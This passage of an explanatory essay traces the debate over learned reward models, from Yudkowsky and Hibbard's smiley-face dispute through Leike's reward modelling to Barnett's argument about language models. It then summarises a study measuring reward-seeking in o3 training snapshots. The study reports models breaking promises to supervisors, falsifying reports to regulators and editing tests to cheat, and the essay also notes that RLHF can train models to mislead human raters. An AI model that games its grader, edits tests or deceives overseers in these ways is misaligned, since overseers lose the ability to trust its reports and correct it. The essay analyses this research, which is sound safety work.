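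1. A network learns its concept of happiness from a limited set of labelled examples, and many different concepts fit the same labels.
2. People's own concept depends partly on values that only come into play in cases nobody has met yet, so the labels contain no information about those cases.
3. While the system is weak, it can earn reward only by pleasing people. A wrong concept then leads to the same behaviour as the right one, and nobody corrects it.
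4. A superintelligent system can create whatever its learned concept scores highest, including objects unlike anything in the training data.
5. By then, people can no longer correct it.

The conclusion is that a system could behave well throughout training and then fill the galaxy with microscopic smiling faces.

The first premise rests on counting the ways to sort images. An image of four black-or-white pixels has 16 possible versions, and there are 2¹⁶, or 65,536, ways to sort those versions into "smile" and "not a smile". Labelling ten of them still leaves 64 ways to sort the other six. An image of 256 by 256 pixels has 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible versions, so no realistic number of labels comes close to determining how to sort the rest. How the network sorts them depends on its inductive bias, meaning the kinds of rule that its design and training favour.

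To support the second premise, Yudkowsky imagined training a system on pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece. The system could not learn from these pictures whether to switch off life support for a patient who still breathes but whose brain is largely destroyed, because nobody in ancient Greece faced that choice.

Even a perfect smile detector would not satisfy him. A powerful system rewarded for real human smiles could get more reward by fixing people's faces into permanent smiles than by making anyone happy. This is a separate problem, in which the network correctly learns a concept that the engineers were wrong to choose.

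Hibbard (2006) replied by email that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser more accurate than people, which would not mistake tiny smiley faces for real ones. In *Reply to AIRisk* (Hibbard, 2006), he called the objection contradictory because it assumed a machine clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a face. In 2004 he had also revised the proposal so that the recogniser kept learning from whether people agreed with it, while a separate process learned how to act.

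Yudkowsky (2006) replied the next day that intelligence does not correct a system's goals. A machine that can tell a smiley from a person would still be rewarded for making smileys if its reward counted them. He thought the revision had the same flaw, since a machine could mass-produce whatever its recogniser classified as a person agreeing.

Hibbard's contradiction disappears once the reward model and the policy are separate networks, because a clever policy can exploit a crude reward model. The optimised nonsense that received high scores from the top-ranked Skywork model is a small-scale example. The number of possible concepts does show that labels alone don't determine what a network learns, but it doesn't follow that the network will learn something strange. Reward models built on language models start with a lot of information about human concepts, which is presumably why the one trained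 on Reddit summaries was so sensitive to meaning. The fifth premise is also disputable, because it depends on how suddenly a system becomes too powerful to correct.

### When judging is easier than doing

Leike, Krueger and colleagues, mainly at DeepMind, made the most developed case for learned rewards in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). They proposed training a reward model on a user's feedback while a policy learns from the reward model's scores.

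Their main argument is that judging an outcome is often easier than producing it, as with the simulated robot's backflip. If this holds for harder tasks, people can train systems to do things they can't do themselves. They also argue that feedback can continue as the policy changes. When the policy finds a strange way to earn reward, people can rate it lower, and the reward model learns from the correction. This challenges Yudkowsky's third and fifth premises, because it lets people label new kinds of behaviour as they appear.

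Leike and colleagues did not claim that this would always work. Their case depends on several conditions:

- The reward model must be able to learn the user's intentions accurately enough.
- Judging must really be easier than doing. For a yes-or-no question, checking the answer can take as much knowledge as giving it, though asking for an explanation can help.
- Feedback must cover the situations that the policy reaches, and training must prevent unacceptable mistakes even when they are rare.
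- The policy must not exploit errors in the reward model or tamper with the process that produces the reward.
- The policy must end up pursuing what the reward model scores highly. They called a failure here the "reward-result gap".

They suggested using the same method to train helper systems for outcomes too complex for one person to judge. A user judging a long fantasy novel, for example, could have one helper summarise the plot and another check the grammar. Each helper's task must be easier to judge than the novel, and errors must not build up from one level to the next.

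The Atari experiments support the argument for continuing feedback, though the clearest test used labels that a program generated from the true score. People are less reliable judges. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* found that training a model on human feedback can lead people to accept more of its wrong answers, and more of this mistaken feedback would reinforce the error.

Continuing feedback also works only if people have time to respond. It can correct a policy that gradually drifts towards bad behaviour, but not one whose first serious mistake is irreversible or prevents further correction.

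### Barnett and the language models

By 2023, GPT-4 could give reasonable answers to ordinary moral questions. Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that this should make Yudkowsky and two of his MIRI colleagues, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger, more optimistic.

Barnett agreed that they had never expected a superintelligence to be unable to understand people. He was arguing about "value identification", the problem of building a function that rates how good any outcome is, in a form that engineers can use. Understanding alone does not solve this problem, because a system might understand human values and still lie about them or stay silent. Barnett quoted MIRI researchers who had treated value identification as hard. In a 2017 talk, for example, Soares discussed the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron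 and the broom floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" as a fictional depiction of AI.

Barnett pointed out that GPT-4 usually does what its user means and can distinguish good outcomes from bad ones in text nearly as well as an average person. He predicted that engineers would soon be able to ask a later model whether an outcome was good and use its answers as an adequate value function. Generative reward models now work in much this way. Barnett claimed only that one of two difficult problems looked easier than before, not that GPT-4 cared about human values.

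Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he had not thought since 1996 that a superintelligence would struggle to predict what people approve of. He thought the hard part was shaping what a system prefers. The complexity of human values makes this harder, because much more has to end up in the system's preferences exactly right. As a comparison, a MIRI research agenda that Barnett quotes notes that people understand that evolution "intended" sex for reproduction, but that this knowledge doesn't make them object to contraceptives.

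The older texts support both accounts. The research agenda said that working out the intended goals was not enough. But in *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky wrote that "the real problem of Friendly AI is one of communication", meaning communication of the boundaries of categories such as "good". This fits Barnett's claim that specifying values was once expected to be part of the difficulty.

One participant restated the disagreement in terms of information. If human values are complex, they argued, a system is unlikely to acquire them by chance. But a short instruction to ask GPT what is good now points to roughly the right values, so engineers have much less to specify. Another commenter objected that an instruction to phone a random stranger is just as short and solves nothing. A third replied that a stranger would be slow and lack context, while a language model can be part of the system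 that makes the decision. This explains why a model is more convenient to consult than a stranger, but engineers still have to make the system act on the advice.

Barnett's evidence is about behaviour as well as knowledge. In a comment a year later, he stressed that language models usually carry out instructions as intended, whereas many people around 2015 had expected AI systems to pursue a flawed goal to its literal extreme. Vojta Kovarik, who mostly sided with Yudkowsky, accepted that current models do care about people's preferences. He doubted that powerful models would do so robustly, which would require them to care about nothing else, generalise correctly and hold up under much stronger optimisation. He said he would become more optimistic if developers could make models resistant to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) without extra filters on inputs and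 outputs.

### Three separate questions

Much of this dispute runs together three questions:

1. Does the network rank ordinary cases well?
2. Does its ranking survive strong optimisation?
3. Does a policy trained on it come to pursue the same thing?

On familiar cases, the evidence favours Hibbard, Leike and Barnett. InstructGPT's reward model correctly predicted new labellers' choices almost as often as labellers agreed with each other. Larger reward models are better at recognising planted errors and wrong answers, but not clearly better at predicting subjective choices. Yudkowsky's argument already assumes that the network works well on familiar cases, so this success does not refute it.

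The evidence from strong optimisation mostly favours Yudkowsky. True quality rises and then falls as a policy exploits a frozen reward model. The feeding robot that moved the spoon behind the patient's head is a modest version of the smiling faces, since its reward model had done very well on test pairs. Fresh labels and adversarial training support Leike's side, because their benefits show that developers can delay or correct at least some of these failures. None of the experiments involved a policy that could prevent people from correcting it, so they don't test Yudkowsky's fifth premise.

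Even a reward that ranked every outcome correctly would not determine what the policy pursues. In Hibbard's proposal, the recogniser is permanently part of the machine and defines its goals. A chat model normally runs without its reward model after training, and its behaviour depends on the tendencies the rewards reinforced. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, recall a game-playing agent rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The reward was correct, but the agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin.

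### Models that side with their grader

Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied another goal that a policy could learn from a correct reward, which is to satisfy the grader, the automatic process that scores a model's output, such as a reward model or a set of software tests. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to its estimate of what the grader rewards. A reward-seeking model behaves differently from one that follows the developers' intentions only when the grader rewards something other than what the developers want.

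Stating such a conflict in the prompt is unreliable, because a model may recognise it as a test. In one transcript, a model chose the users' preference because it expected graders to reward that choice. Højmark and colleagues instead changed the model's beliefs by further training:

1. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and company memos, describing a world in which the grader prefers one thing and another authority prefers the opposite. The documents did not describe how AI models behave, so there was no behaviour to imitate.
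2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks and measured how far their behaviour differed in the direction of the grader's supposed preference.

The opposing authority is necessary because a model can extend its beliefs about one authority to another. In early trials, the documents described only one authority. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that EU law preferred a certain coding style, concluded that the leadership must agree, and adopted the style.

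The researchers tested the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. They had trained one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The measurements mostly identified the right authority, but the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

They then studied four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. The first experiments used harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the snapshots sided with the grader more as training went on, though the rise was clear on some sets and uncertain on others. The results changed comparatively little when the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and EU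 law, so later snapshots were not simply more responsive to authority in general.

The next experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish its coding task only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Snapshot of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
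|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points for the early snapshot to 78 for the late one. The late snapshot already broke the promise about 87% of the time before reading any documents, so the first set did not make it less honest. The large change came from the second set, which nearly stopped it from breaking the promise. In a second test, where the model could falsify reports to regulators, the gap was also small for the early snapshot and large for the late one.

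These results support Yudkowsky and his colleagues' distinction between knowing what people want and acting on it. In one transcript, the late snapshot recalled that the leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure, reasoned that its answers were usually graded on passing the tests, and broke the promise. The researchers picked this transcript as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such reasoning occurs. The results are also a problem for Leike and colleagues' last condition, because the policy had come to pursue the grader's approval, which differs from the outcome the reward is meant to measure.

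The 9% figure somewhat supports the case for better rewards, since the late snapshot mostly kept its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. An accurate reward can therefore produce good behaviour when the model expects to be graded, but this gives no assurance that the model will behave well when it doesn't expect grading or when the grader is wrong.

Barnett's argument is less affected because it concerned finished chat models, while these snapshots had no safety training. The study also covers only one training run and mostly short coding tasks. The grader in its documents was an automatic code grader, not a reward model trained on human preferences. Training on the documents may have changed the models in other ways. Differences between the documents for each authority could bias any single measurement, but they can't easily explain the growth from early to late snapshots,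 which were trained on the same documents.

Other models provide some evidence. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained a version of gpt-oss-120b on coding tasks where it learned to cheat by editing the tests. On one choice of coding style, the average shift towards the grader was 86 percentage points for this version and 33 for the original. Training Kimi K2.5, an open-weight Chinese model, to cheat in a similar way raised the shift only from 2 to 15 points. The documents never mentioned the cheating methods, so these models seem to have learned something broader than the methods themselves.

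A more accurate reward model would remove opportunities to cheat but would not by itself remove reward-seeking. A policy that correctly predicts the grader's preferences earns the same reward as one that follows the developers' intentions, so the reward does not favour the second. Højmark and colleagues suggest repeating their measurement during training, because a sudden rise could warn developers that the grader has begun to reward something they did not intend. They have not yet tested whether the warning would come early enough to be useful.
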